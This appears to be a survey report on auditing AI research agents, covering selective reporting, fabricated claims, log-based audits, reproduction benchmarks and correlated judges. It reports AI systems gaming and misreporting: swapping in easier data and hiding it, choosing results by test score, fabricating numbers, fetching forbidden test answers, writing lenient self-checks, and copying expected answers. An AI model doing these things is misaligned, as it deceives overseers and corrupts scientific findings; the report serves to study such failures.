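CDO1 was the clear success, but Kosmos nominated the gene after analysing the same data that the audit used. If the dataset covers about 20,000 genes, about 78 of them (0.39%) correlate as strongly as CDO1 does, and a system that searched every gene would almost certainly find one. The result would be much stronger evidence if Kosmos had picked CDO1 from the literature on metabolism and stress before looking at the data. Only a record of the search could show whether it did, because the correlation is the same either way.

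The audit found one success in three, which looks much worse than the developer's 79.4%. The two figures are compatible because the developer's measures individual statements and the audit's measures headline hypotheses, and a report's main conclusion can be unsupported even when most of its statements are correct.

### Choosing the result that looks best

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether AI scientist systems choose what to report in misleading ways. (This Luo is not the one behind BrainBench.) They examined two open-source systems that do machine learning research, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2.

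Luo and colleagues invented a task so that neither system could know it from training. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule decides whether to accept it, for example "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red". The AI scientist system must develop a program that learns the rule from labelled examples and then write a paper about it. Because Luo and colleagues controlled all the data, they could design a separate test for each of four failures.

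To check whether AI research systems pick easy tests, auditors offered them 20 datasets of varying difficulty under meaningless names. When the instructions listed the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of The AI Scientist v2's choices came from the easiest of five levels, compared with 18% when the instructions left the scores out. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were.

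Luo and colleagues tested for the second failure, training on the test data, by giving 20% or 30% of the test items the wrong label. A program that had not trained on those items should then score no more than about 80% or 70%, respectively. They found no sign that either system had trained on the test items. But The AI Scientist v2 reported perfect accuracy in three of its 20 runs, in which it had used only part of the data or made up an easier dataset. Some of the resulting papers did not mention the change of data.

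The third was reporting only the more flattering of two equally good measures of accuracy. Neither system did this consistently, but their choices depended on which measure the instructions mentioned first.

Luo and colleagues did find the fourth failure, selecting results by their test scores. Researchers normally split their data into three parts. They fit a model on the training data, compare versions of it on the validation data, and use the test data once, at the end, to estimate how the chosen version will do on new cases. Luo's team took sets of five finished candidates, ranked from best to worst, and reversed the test scores while leaving the training and validation scores alone. A system that ignored test scores when choosing would have made the same choices as before.

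| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory: original scores | Agent Laboratory: reversed test scores | AI Scientist v2: original scores | AI Scientist v2: reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

When the test scores were reversed, The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the worst training and validation results about half the time. Once a test score is used to pick the winner, it no longer estimates performance on new cases, because the winning score is partly luck. If a system tries 50 programs that are each truly 70% accurate, and their test errors are independent, the best will score around 80% on a test of 100 items.

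Both systems ran on models that are now old. But they select candidates this way because their developers gave the ranking component access to the test scores, and a better model in the same design could do the same.

### Why unreported attempts matter more than visible errors

If the percentages in a table add up to 110, a reader can discount that table and still use the rest of the paper. Unreported analyses can weaken the evidence far more, but the tests of reviewers showed that they leave no such visible error in the paper.

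In the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of them true, researchers ran one test per hypothesis, and 64% of their significant findings were true. Now suppose that an AI system runs 20 independent tests of each hypothesis and writes a report if any test is significant. Nearly all 100 true hypotheses will produce a report, but each false hypothesis has a 64% chance of producing one (1 − 0.95²⁰), which adds about 577 reports. Only 15% of the reports are then true, although each looks the same as a report of a single test.

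In practice, 20 analyses of the same data overlap and give fewer than 20 independent chances, so the damage would usually be smaller. Selection would still make findings look more impressive, whereas honest errors sometimes make them look weaker. Better AI systems may make the problem worse, since they can run more analyses while making fewer of the mistakes that would make a reader suspicious. An average Kosmos run includes 166 data analysis tasks, and each discovery it reports draws on only eight or nine tasks in all. Many of the other tasks will have addressed different questions, but a reader of the report can't tell how many were failed attempts at the same question.

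Ding and colleagues recommend preregistering AI-generated hypotheses in a shared record, which would make it harder to report only the results that worked. Software can keep this record with almost no extra work. Like published prompts, the record helps only if the user can't pick the best of several runs.

### How much logs and code help an auditor

Luo and colleagues also measured how much seeing the work behind a paper helps an auditor. For each of the four failures, they assembled 200 projects, half with the failure and half without, so guessing would be right half the time. They told an AI model (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) which failure to look for and had it judge each project, first from the paper alone and then with the logs and code as well.

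| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Picking unsuitable tests | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Training on test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misusing a measure of accuracy | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selecting results by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor was guessing when it had only the paper. A stronger model might do somewhat better, but no model can find a fault from a paper that contains no trace of it.

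An accuracy of 74% is still modest. With logs and code, the auditor caught 78% of the faults but also raised false alarms on 30% of the sound projects. If only one project in ten had a given fault, an overseer who screened 100 projects would get about 8 correct warnings and 27 false ones. Such warnings are useful for choosing which logs to read closely, but not for rejecting work automatically. Two kinds of fault also occurred too rarely in the systems' own projects, so Luo and colleagues planted them and altered the logs to match. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

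A newer test found a larger gap. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, describe an AI scientist system that saves every step of its work in an organised record. They took 50 claims from the system's research on variable stars, altered 25 of them to exaggerate the results, and asked a recent OpenAI model to find the altered ones. They scored the model with F1, which is high only if it flags most of the altered claims and most of its flags are correct. The average F1 was 0.965 when the model had the record and 0.268 when it had only the report. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.67, so without the record the model evidently missed most of the altered claims.

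The same auditor did less well with Kosmos's records of similar work. In one case the altered report gave the share of stars with data in a certain colour band as 58.7%, when the true figure was 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught this, because the number was in a separate file that the summary referred to. So it isn't enough for a developer to hand over a huge folder of logs. However, Queen and colleagues designed both the record and the test, and every error they planted contradicted something in the record. Errors of that kind are probably among the easier ones to find.

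In one experiment, eight people had an hour to find planted errors in a paper. The four who could question an AI auditor connected to the record found an average of 3.5 errors, and the four who had only the paper and code averaged 0.25. The second group had no AI tools, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the record and how much from having an AI assistant.

The most convincing evidence in Queen and colleagues' paper concerns faults that nobody planted. They had several AI systems build models to predict the effects of protein mutations, without access to the test answers. Kosmos retrieved the answers from the internet anyway. DiscoveryAgent itself had downloaded test data in an earlier run, despite an instruction not to. Its developers found the step where this happened, returned to an earlier checkpoint and reran the work with tighter restrictions. Someone who read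 only the final reports might have seen an excellent score and no sign that the system had obtained test data.

### Do the paper and the code agree?

An auditor who has the code can check a paper's numbers against it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues did this in *FABSCORE* for 144 AI-generated papers, mostly from machine learning. A coding agent listed each numerical result and figure, looked for contradictions between the paper and the code, and ran the code when reading it was inconclusive. Of 6,978 claims, the agent verified 50.0%, could not check 28.8%, and classed 21.2% as fabricated.

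"Fabricated" here means that a paper doesn't match its code or the code's output, regardless of intent. In most cases, the program did not run the experiment the paper described. One paper reported a success rate of 85.5% for its method, supposedly the share of attempts that reached a goal, but the code made no such attempts and only added random noise to the number 0.85. In other cases, the experiment was real but its result was misreported. For instance, one paper reported an improvement of about 10 percentage points when the system's own results file gave 2.2.

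Human experts reviewed the 144 fabrications that the agent had flagged in 30 papers and confirmed 142. Its flags are therefore very reliable, but this doesn't show how many fabrications it missed. When Chen and colleagues used a different coding agent on the same papers, it produced more false positives, but the experts confirmed 270 of its findings. Unless the second agent divided the papers into more claims, the first one missed at least 128 fabrications, and the overall figure of 21.2% is too low.

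More than half of the claims from one 2025 system were fabricated, compared with 0.4% of those from FARS, a 2026 system. However, 10% of FARS papers contained at least one fabricated claim. The Agents4Science conference allowed people to supervise the AI authors, and 59% of its accepted papers and 81% of a sample of rejected ones contained a fabrication. The conference's AI reviewers had questioned only 14% of the fabricated claims.

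An audit requires complete files. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 188 projects by AI research agents and found that 92 could not be audited, usually because a dataset or a trained model was missing. They treat these projects as unverifiable rather than inconsistent, which is fair to the systems. An overseer could reasonably be stricter, since a developer who knows that missing files lead to a lenient verdict has little reason to supply them.

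More recent agents do better on honesty, though not on everything else. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to published or forthcoming papers in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. All the work could be done on a computer. The scientists also set the conditions a good follow-up had to meet, and the agents saw these in advance. Nine agents wrote 135 papers. None met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity part of the check, most often because the paper did not match its code or its numbers contradicted the logs.

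Six of the nine agents failed the integrity check on every paper. The other three were among the newest. Claude Opus 5.5 passed on 4 of 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and GPT-6 Astra on 11. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge and may have favoured its own work, but the other two agents also did much better than the rest. The standard was strict, since a paper failed if it failed any one of many items. Some of the scientists' other conditions required a new method to beat an old one, and nobody could be sure that was possible.

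In a typical failure, an agent checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of its schedule. It then wrote a program to confirm that every experiment was finished, but based the program on the schedule instead of the plan, so the program reported that 41 of 41 experiments were complete. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 submissions and found this general kind of lenient checking in 58.

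If the newest agents keep improving, overseers will find fewer mismatches between papers and code. This would reduce one kind of false claim, but a badly designed study can still reach the wrong conclusion even if it is reported accurately. For example, FabScore would have verified the hazard ratio of Kosmos's 12-gene score, because the calculation was correct.

### Experts who had already studied the question

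In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a method they call shadow evaluation. They took research questions from two teams whose machine learning papers were not yet public, and gave each question to an AI agent with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders know the question better than almost any ordinary reviewer would. Having tried to answer it themselves helps them judge whether the agent's paper does.

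The graders gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had handled all the programming and produced reasonable first ideas. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the tests failed, and wrote up the failures as findings. In one case, the agent studied how to detect when a certain kind of model is being used on data unlike its training data. It tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. The grader called this "a huge leap". An overseer should take this mistake seriously, since SCORE's replication rates don't cover claims that an effect is absent.

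The logs contained no evidence that the agents had hidden experiments or invented data in the final papers. Five times, a subordinate agent misreported a result, and each time the main agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught it. The agents also dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Still, one grader thought the results clearly came from choices made after the fact. The agents seem to have reported honestly on research that didn't support their conclusions.

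Two papers are a very small sample, and both were in machine learning. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, might have preferred their own approach, and had co-written the evaluation. The scores were so low that these biases probably didn't change the verdicts, but they would matter for a borderline paper. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems.

### Hypotheses that worked in the laboratory

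None of these audits included a physical test, but some AI-generated hypotheses have passed one. Luo and colleagues point to a "Robot Scientist" from 2009 that identified the functions of yeast genes, and to Robin, a predecessor of Kosmos. Human researchers tested Robin's drug candidates in the laboratory. Mitchener and colleagues cite the Virtual Lab, a group of AI agents that designed new nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against the virus that causes COVID-19. In the liver fibrosis study, two of the three drugs that Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist chose worked in human cells, while neither of the expert's two choices did.

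These results are good evidence that AI systems can generate correct hypotheses that people had not yet tested. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens, because developers are more likely to publicise a success than a failure. The liver study is unusually informative because it includes results for all five drugs, but that is a very small sample. If two of the five drugs were going to work regardless of who picked them, both would be among the AI system's three choices 30% of the time by chance.

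The experiments also tested different things. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) proposes that scientists report each claim at its level on a ladder: computational candidate, support in vitro (in cells or a test tube), independent replication, causal mechanism, and claim about treatment. The liver drugs have reached the second level. Kosmos's SOD2 claim was still a computational candidate when its developers published it, although the wording "may reduce fibrosis in humans" sounds closer to a claim about treatment.

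A system with a low success rate can still be useful. If one hypothesis in five is right and a cell test costs little, a laboratory that tests ten can expect two correct ones. An overseer deciding whether to start a trial in patients needs much better odds for each claim. To estimate how often the system is right, she would need to test a random sample of everything it proposed, including the hypotheses that its developers or users found least exciting.

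## Re-running the analysis with AI agents

Testing a random sample of an AI system's hypotheses in the laboratory can take months. If the system has supplied its data, an overseer can have another AI agent redo the analysis the same day, often for a few dollars. AI agents have become much better at this since 2024. But the new analysis uses the same data, so it can check only part of the claim.

### What a re-run can catch

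How much a re-run can reveal depends on how much of the original analysis the checker replaces.

| What the checker does | What stays the same | Problems this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the original code again | Data, method and code | Misreported numbers, missing files |
| Writes new code from the report's description | Data and method | Coding mistakes, steps the report left out |
| Makes other reasonable choices | Data | Results that depend on one fragile choice |

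Agent A estimated the link between vitamin D and depression at −0.045. If its program had actually produced −0.0045, running it again would expose the error. If the program had wrongly counted unanswered questions as zeros, running it again would repeat the mistake, but a second programmer working from the description probably wouldn't make it. If Agent A had done everything correctly, the checker would have to change which people to include or which factors to adjust for, as Agent B did, to find that the association can vanish.

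Re-running the analysis can't show that the survey reached the wrong people, that the result was luck, or that depressed people have less vitamin D because they spend less time outdoors. The 45 false findings in the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses would all reproduce exactly.

A successful re-run can also miss coding mistakes. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026) found in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* that more than 85% of published claims were computationally reproducible. An earlier account of the project, *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, reports coding errors in about 25% of its 110 papers, not counting minor problems such as missing software packages. These shares total more than 100%, so some papers must have had both reproducible results and faulty code. When the teams tried other reasonable analyses, 72% of the significant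 estimates stayed significant in the same direction. More experienced teams found lower robustness, which suggests that a result's chance of passing depends partly on who checks it.

### How often published results reproduce

In SCORE's reproducibility study, Miske and colleagues (2026) examined 600 social and behavioural science papers. The Center for Open Science reports that data were available for only 24% of them. Analysts tried to reproduce results from 143 papers, and their success depended heavily on what the authors had shared.

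| Papers | Reproduced at least approximately | Reproduced precisely |
|---|---|---|
| All 143 | 74% | 54% |
| Authors shared data and code | 91% | 77% |
| Analysts had to rebuild the dataset from public sources | 38% | 11% |

Analysts therefore confirmed the numbers, at least approximately, in about 106 of the 600 papers (18%). Nobody could check most of the rest, and missing data are not evidence that a finding is wrong.

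A failed reproduction can also have innocent causes. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, a summary of the study, lists several, including incomplete documentation, differences between computers and mistakes by the person doing the check. The table does not prove that sharing makes papers more accurate, since careful researchers may be more willing to share. The proportion of journals in the sample that required authors to share data rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% in 2025.

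An overseer of an AI system has an advantage here, because she can refuse any report submitted without its data and code. Confidential medical records would still be a problem, because the system's developer may not be allowed to share them.

### A trial with 288 researchers

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, tested whether a chatbot helps people with this work. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team a published social science paper, its data and code, and seven hours. The teams had to reproduce a few chosen results, look for coding errors, and propose and run two new robustness checks.

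Human-only teams worked without AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and could not read the paper, data or code themselves.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found (average) | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found (average) | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
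| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The organisers had already reproduced every chosen result with only small adjustments, such as new file paths, so the failures came from the teams and their tools rather than the papers.

AI-assisted teams reproduced about as many results as human-only teams but found fewer than half as many major errors, meaning errors that could affect the paper's claims. The difference in minor errors could easily be chance. The AI-assisted teams may have found fewer major errors because people with ChatGPT read the code less carefully. But that would predict more errors found by the AI-assisted teams that used ChatGPT least, and those teams tended to find fewer, though the groups were too small to settle the question. Someone who looked only at reproduction rates would have missed the difference in major errors.

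The trial ran from February to November 2024, mostly with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and people on the AI-led teams relayed files and instructions to a chatbot. The 37% figure is now mainly of historical interest, and Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues call it a probable lower bound. The finding about missed errors concerns how people work with an assistant, so it could still hold with better models, but it needs a new test.

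### What agents could do by 2026

Agents still did badly in 2025. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) tested how well they could rate the reproducibility of social science papers on a four-level scale. The best existing agent was right 21.4% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. An improved version reached 36.6%.

Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, report much better results on an easier task. They built SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 tasks from 54 papers, and gave agents the data and code with identifying details removed. Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code was missing. For the rest, they kept only results that had come out the same in three manual runs.

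Anthropic's Claude Code completed 93.4% of the tasks correctly, and OpenAI's Codex completed 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0% of the papers, compared with 35.8% for Codex. Much of the gap came from obstacles such as missing software packages and file paths that existed only on the authors' computers. Claude Code got past all of them, while Codex failed to produce an answer for 17.8% of the tasks. These figures measure how well agents handle good materials, so they don't conflict with SCORE's lower reproduction rates.

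Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues set a harder test in *Read the Paper, Write the Code* by withholding the code. For each of 48 economics and political science papers that people had already reproduced, a language model wrote a description of the methods without any results and blanked out the numbers in the tables. Another agent then had to fill in the tables using only the description and the data.

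The best system, which ran on GPT-5.4, gave 91% of its regression coefficients (estimates of how strongly one variable goes with another) the same sign as in the paper. More than 80% fell within the original 95% confidence interval. But it produced only about 81% of the coefficients. If the missing ones count as failures, it got the sign right 74% of the time, while always guessing "positive" would be right 68% of the time. Unlike that guess, however, the agent also estimated the size of effects, and it was usually close.

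This system cost $7.54 and took 35 minutes per paper. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 to reproduce one study at ten leading economics journals.

Errors arose most often because the paper left out a detail that affected the numbers. In one case the paper did not explain how the data file coded political parties, so one agent assumed that Democrats were coded as 100 and another correctly assumed 200. Re-implementation therefore also tests whether a report describes its method well enough for someone else to follow.

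An overseer shouldn't rely on a single run. Kohler and colleagues ran two agents three times each on 20 papers. The overall grades for most tables were stable, but about half of the individual coefficients differed significantly between runs.

There is less evidence from medicine. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, built an agent that reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 claims from 20 papers based on SEER, a large US cancer registry. Their system then tested other ways of analysing the data and flagged potentially consequential choices in 9.5% of the fully reproduced findings, which an expert could look at first. But all 20 papers use the same registry, so an error in its records could affect many of them, and the re-runs would not reveal it.

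Agents can also attempt a replication on new data, which is a stronger check. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 39 claims that SCORE's researchers had already tried to replicate, 20 successfully and 19 unsuccessfully. The agents had to find suitable new data online where such data existed, plan the analysis, run it and decide whether the claim held. They designed and ran analyses well but struggled to find the data. The models included GPT-5 and older ones, so newer agents may search better. Searching won't help when nobody has collected the data, as with the 19 of the 39 claims that came from experiments.

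### An agent that knows the expected result

A checker that can see the number it is supposed to find may report that number without doing the analysis. In early versions of Kohler and colleagues' system, agents with access to the published results often copied them.

Alizadeh and colleagues measured this with their ten impossible tasks, which each agent attempted three times. Given only the available data and code, Claude Code correctly reported in all 30 attempts that the result could not be reproduced. When it also had the published paper, it did so in only 19. In most of the other 11, it presumably took the answer from the paper, since the data or code needed to calculate it was missing. This problem doesn't show up in Claude Code's average accuracy over all 221 tasks, which was slightly higher with the paper (94.5%) than without it (93.4%).

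Alizadeh and colleagues also told agents to try defensible alternatives and choose the results closest to the published ones. Claude Code then gave the correct answer in 21 of the 30 impossible attempts. The researchers attribute the drop from 30 to these instructions, but the agents also had the published paper, which alone had already lowered Claude Code's score to 19. The instructions made no clear difference for Claude Code, but they probably lowered Codex's score, which fell from 27 with the paper alone to 18 with both.

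Even a paper's title may help the agents. On 28 papers from an older benchmark, both agents scored 100% when they could see titles and authors. Without these details, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%. Alizadeh and colleagues suspect that the agents had been using them to retrieve or infer some answers.

This makes the most direct comparison between agents and human analysts harder to interpret. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the data, the claim and the published paper for 180 SCORE studies. It produced usable estimates for 169 and reached the original conclusion in 80% of these, but its effect size was within 0.05 of the original Cohen's d in only 24%.

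For 82 of the studies, Holtdirk and colleagues could compare the agent with the human analysts from SCORE's robustness study. The agent agreed with the original conclusion in 95% of them, and the human analysts did in 83%. This doesn't show that the agent was more accurate, because an agent that endorsed every paper without opening the data would have scored 100%. Holtdirk and colleagues similarly note that the agent may have stayed closer to the paper, while the human analysts were free to choose their own methods. The agent's effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the original ones and at only 0.11 with those of the human analysts.

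Surprisingly, the agent did about as well with only the abstract, with 22% of its estimates within 0.05 of the original. Kohler and colleagues' results suggest one reason. If methods sections often omit the details that determine the exact numbers, an agent loses little by not seeing those sections. The abstract also usually states the conclusion, and the models may remember some of these papers, which are at least eight years old. But an agent that was mostly copying would have matched far more than a quarter of the effect sizes.

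ReplicatorBench avoids part of this problem because nearly half of its claims failed to replicate, so an agent that always agreed with the paper would be right only about half the time. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) announces another test, which is still in development, to measure whether agents make consistent and justified choices when several analyses are reasonable.

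### Does passing predict truth?

SCORE measured reproducibility, robustness and replicability for overlapping sets of claims, so researchers could test whether claims that pass one check tend to pass the others. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) found only weak correlations between the three pairs of measures (0.30, −0.04 and −0.23).

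They warn that the estimated correlation between reproducibility and robustness is probably wrong, because whether a claim entered the robustness study depended partly on whether it had reproduced. This left few failed reproductions in the comparison, so it's hard to tell how much reproducibility matters. The other estimates are also uncertain, so a negative estimate is not a good reason to think passing one check makes a claim less likely to pass another.

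Passing a reproducibility check may raise the chance that a paper replicates only slightly. Suppose that each check is pass or fail, that 74% of papers reproduce and 49% replicate, as in SCORE, and that the correlation between reproducibility and replicability is 0.30, the highest of the three. Then 58% of the papers that reproduced would replicate, compared with 24% of those that did not. A pass would raise the chance of replication from 49% by only nine percentage points, while a failure would lower it by 25. If the correlation were −0.04, 48% of the papers that reproduced would replicate, compared with 52% of those that did not, and the check would be useless for predicting replication.

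Weak correlations make sense because the checks detect different problems. For example, a researcher can keep excellent records of an experiment that was too small, or carelessly misreport the size of a real effect.

Replication and reproduction rates can rank fields very differently, as education and economics show. Education had SCORE's highest replication rate and economics its lowest, though chance could easily explain that gap. But education had the lowest reproduction rate of any field, at 25%, while economics had nearly the highest, at 70%. That gap is too large for chance to explain. A likely reason is that economics journals more often require authors to share data and code, which makes a paper easier to check but does not make its claims any truer.

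### Rewarding an easy check

An AI system can easily supply working code with every report, so nearly all of its claims will pass a simple re-run, whether or not they are true. Suppose 98% of the 80 true findings in the earlier example pass, along with 95% of the 45 false ones. Then about 35% of the findings that pass are false, compared with 36% before the check. An overseer who sees "reproduced" on each report may feel much more confident, even though she has learned almost nothing about which findings are true.

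Rewarding the system for passing could make matters worse. The easiest way for it to earn more reward is to choose questions that it can answer with clean public data and avoid those that need a difficult new measurement. It could also run 20 analyses and submit the one that worked, which will reproduce perfectly. It could even pass without doing an experiment. The program in Chen and colleagues' audit that only added random noise to 0.85 would give about the same success rate every time, and only someone who read the code would know that no experiment had been done.

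The checker can go wrong in the same way if the overseer rewards it for successful reproductions. On the impossible tasks, Claude Code gave a wrong answer in 11 of 30 attempts merely because it had the paper. An agent trained to report success would have a stronger reason to fill in missing results.

Re-running an analysis is more useful as a minimum requirement. When an AI system has supplied its own data, code and software environment, few innocent explanations for a failed reproduction remain, so the overseer can reasonably send the report back. A pass should only qualify the claim for stronger checks. The overseer should withhold the reported results from the checking agent until it has finished, and have it write its own code as well as run the original. She can also give the agent some reports with data removed or numbers altered, to measure how often it notices.

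## What a judge of this accuracy can do as a filter or a training signal

After an AI system's report passes the mechanical checks, the overseer still has to decide whether to believe the claim, pay for a test or reward the system. A judge about as good as SCORE's human forecasters, whose median AUC was 0.76, is modestly useful for sorting finished claims. Using its ratings to train the system that writes the claims is riskier, because the system can learn to produce whatever the judge overrates.

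### How much a filter improves a pool of claims

AUC measures how well a judge ranks claims, but a filter also needs a threshold. Suppose again that the judge's scores for true and false claims form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.76, the averages of the two curves are one standard deviation apart. A threshold halfway between them gives a sensitivity and a specificity of about 69%, so the judge accepts 69% of true claims and 31% of false ones. (This treats the claims that replicate as the true ones, although replication labels are noisy.)

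Bayes' rule gives the share of accepted claims that are true:

share true = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

If half of the claims in the pool are true, 69% of the claims the judge accepts are true. If only 10% are true, the judge would accept 69 true claims and 278 false ones out of every 1,000, so about 20% of the accepted claims would be true.

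In terms of odds, the same rule is that acceptance multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the likelihood ratio, sensitivity / (1 − specificity). This ratio is about 2.24 for this judge, so at a base rate of 10%, acceptance raises the odds from 1:9 to about 2.24:9.

These results are uncertain because the AUC has a wide margin of error (0.60 to 0.92). If 10% of the judged claims are true, between 13% and 37% of the accepted claims would be true across that range.

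The overseer could also set a stricter threshold. The table shows what happens to 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true.

| Share of false claims accepted | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that are true | The same share if the base rate were 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 69 | 278 | 20% | 69% |
| 5% | 26 | 45 | 37% | 84% |
| 1% | 9 | 9 | 51% | 90% |

To raise the share of true claims from a base rate of 10% to 80% just by being stricter, she would have to reject all but about one in 400 true claims. That figure depends on the extreme ends of the bell curves, which nobody has measured.

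A filter can save a laboratory money even if four of every five claims it accepts are false. Finding one true claim takes ten tests on average when claims are drawn at random from this pool, but only five when the laboratory tests just the accepted claims, which halves the cost of each discovery.

### Ioannidis's argument and cheap hypotheses

John Ioannidis applied the same arithmetic to journals in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005), with the significance test as the filter. In the earlier example, where 100 of 1,000 hypotheses were true, 64% of the significant findings were true. Ioannidis added a term for bias, the share of otherwise negative analyses that researchers report as positive. If that share is 30%, the true findings rise from 80 to 86 and the false ones from 45 to about 302, so only 22% of the reported findings are true.

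His critics mostly accepted the arithmetic but disputed the inputs. Steven Goodman and Sander Greenland objected in 2007 that the result depended largely on the assumed bias, and that the model treats a p-value of 0.0001 the same as one of 0.049. Leah Jager and Jeffrey Leek estimated in 2014, from p-values in the abstracts of leading medical journals, that only about 14% of reported findings were false. But their method assumes that false findings produce evenly spread p-values, which they don't if researchers report the best of several analyses. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe the base rate or the amount of bias directly.

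With an AI system, both inputs can get worse quickly. When the system in the earlier example ran 20 tests of each hypothesis and reported any success, only 15% of its reports were true. Filtering those reports with a judge that has a likelihood ratio of 2.24 would raise that share to 28%, but only if the judge did as well on them as on ordinary papers.

Generating more candidates doesn't solve the problem either. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a system that makes many attempts at a task and submits a random one of those that the judge accepts. Suppose the task is to explain an experimental result, and each independent attempt has a 10% chance of being right. With one attempt, the system has a 7% chance of submitting a correct explanation, because the judge often rejects correct ones. The chance rises to 19.6% with ten attempts, but only to 19.9% with a thousand. After the first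 few attempts, the judge has nearly always accepted at least one explanation, and the chance that the submitted one is right can't exceed the share of accepted explanations that are right, which more attempts don't change.

The judge's error rates may also depend on the system it examines. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that one fixed model judge improved results most when the answers came from weak or medium-strength models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a judge that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. Even if a judge accepted every true claim, rejecting only 17% of false ones would raise the share of true claims from 10% to just 12%.

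### What more judges add

To raise the share of true claims from 10% to 80%, an overseer needs a likelihood ratio of 36, because the odds must rise from 1:9 to 4:1. If judges make their errors independently, their likelihood ratios multiply. Acceptance by four judges gives a combined ratio of 25 and acceptance by five gives 56, so the overseer needs five judges. Of the claims that all five accept, 86% would be true.

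However, requiring all five judges to agree would keep only 16 of the 100 true claims, along with two or three false ones. A majority vote would keep 83 of the true claims but also about 157 false ones, so only 34% of the accepted claims would be true.

Judges' errors are independent if, among true claims and among false claims considered separately, one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Judges who read the same report can hardly meet this condition. If the report leaves out 19 failed analyses, none of the judges can see the omission. If the sample is unrepresentative by chance, they all see the same misleading data. Human experts also share training and tendencies, such as the optimism of traders in replication markets, and language models learn from much of the same text.

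*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much shared errors weaken AI panels. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel did no better than its best member. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

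A standard formula converts the correlation ρ into an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For Kohli's nine models, the result is 2.2. However many similar models the overseer adds, it can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

Kohli's models are now old, but newer ones may share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they are worth 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. It found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found hardly any such difference on their main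 test.

The example with five judges changes a lot when the judges share errors. Suppose that in a fraction ρ of cases all five give the verdict of a single judge, and that in the rest they decide independently. The correlation between any two judges' errors is then ρ. The base rate is still 10%.

| Correlation between errors | Where researchers found it | True claims, among those all five accept |
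|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 86% |
| 0.21 | Ten judges built on small open-weight models | 31% |
| 0.39 | Kohli's nine models | 25% |
| 0.56 | Three frontier models | 23% |

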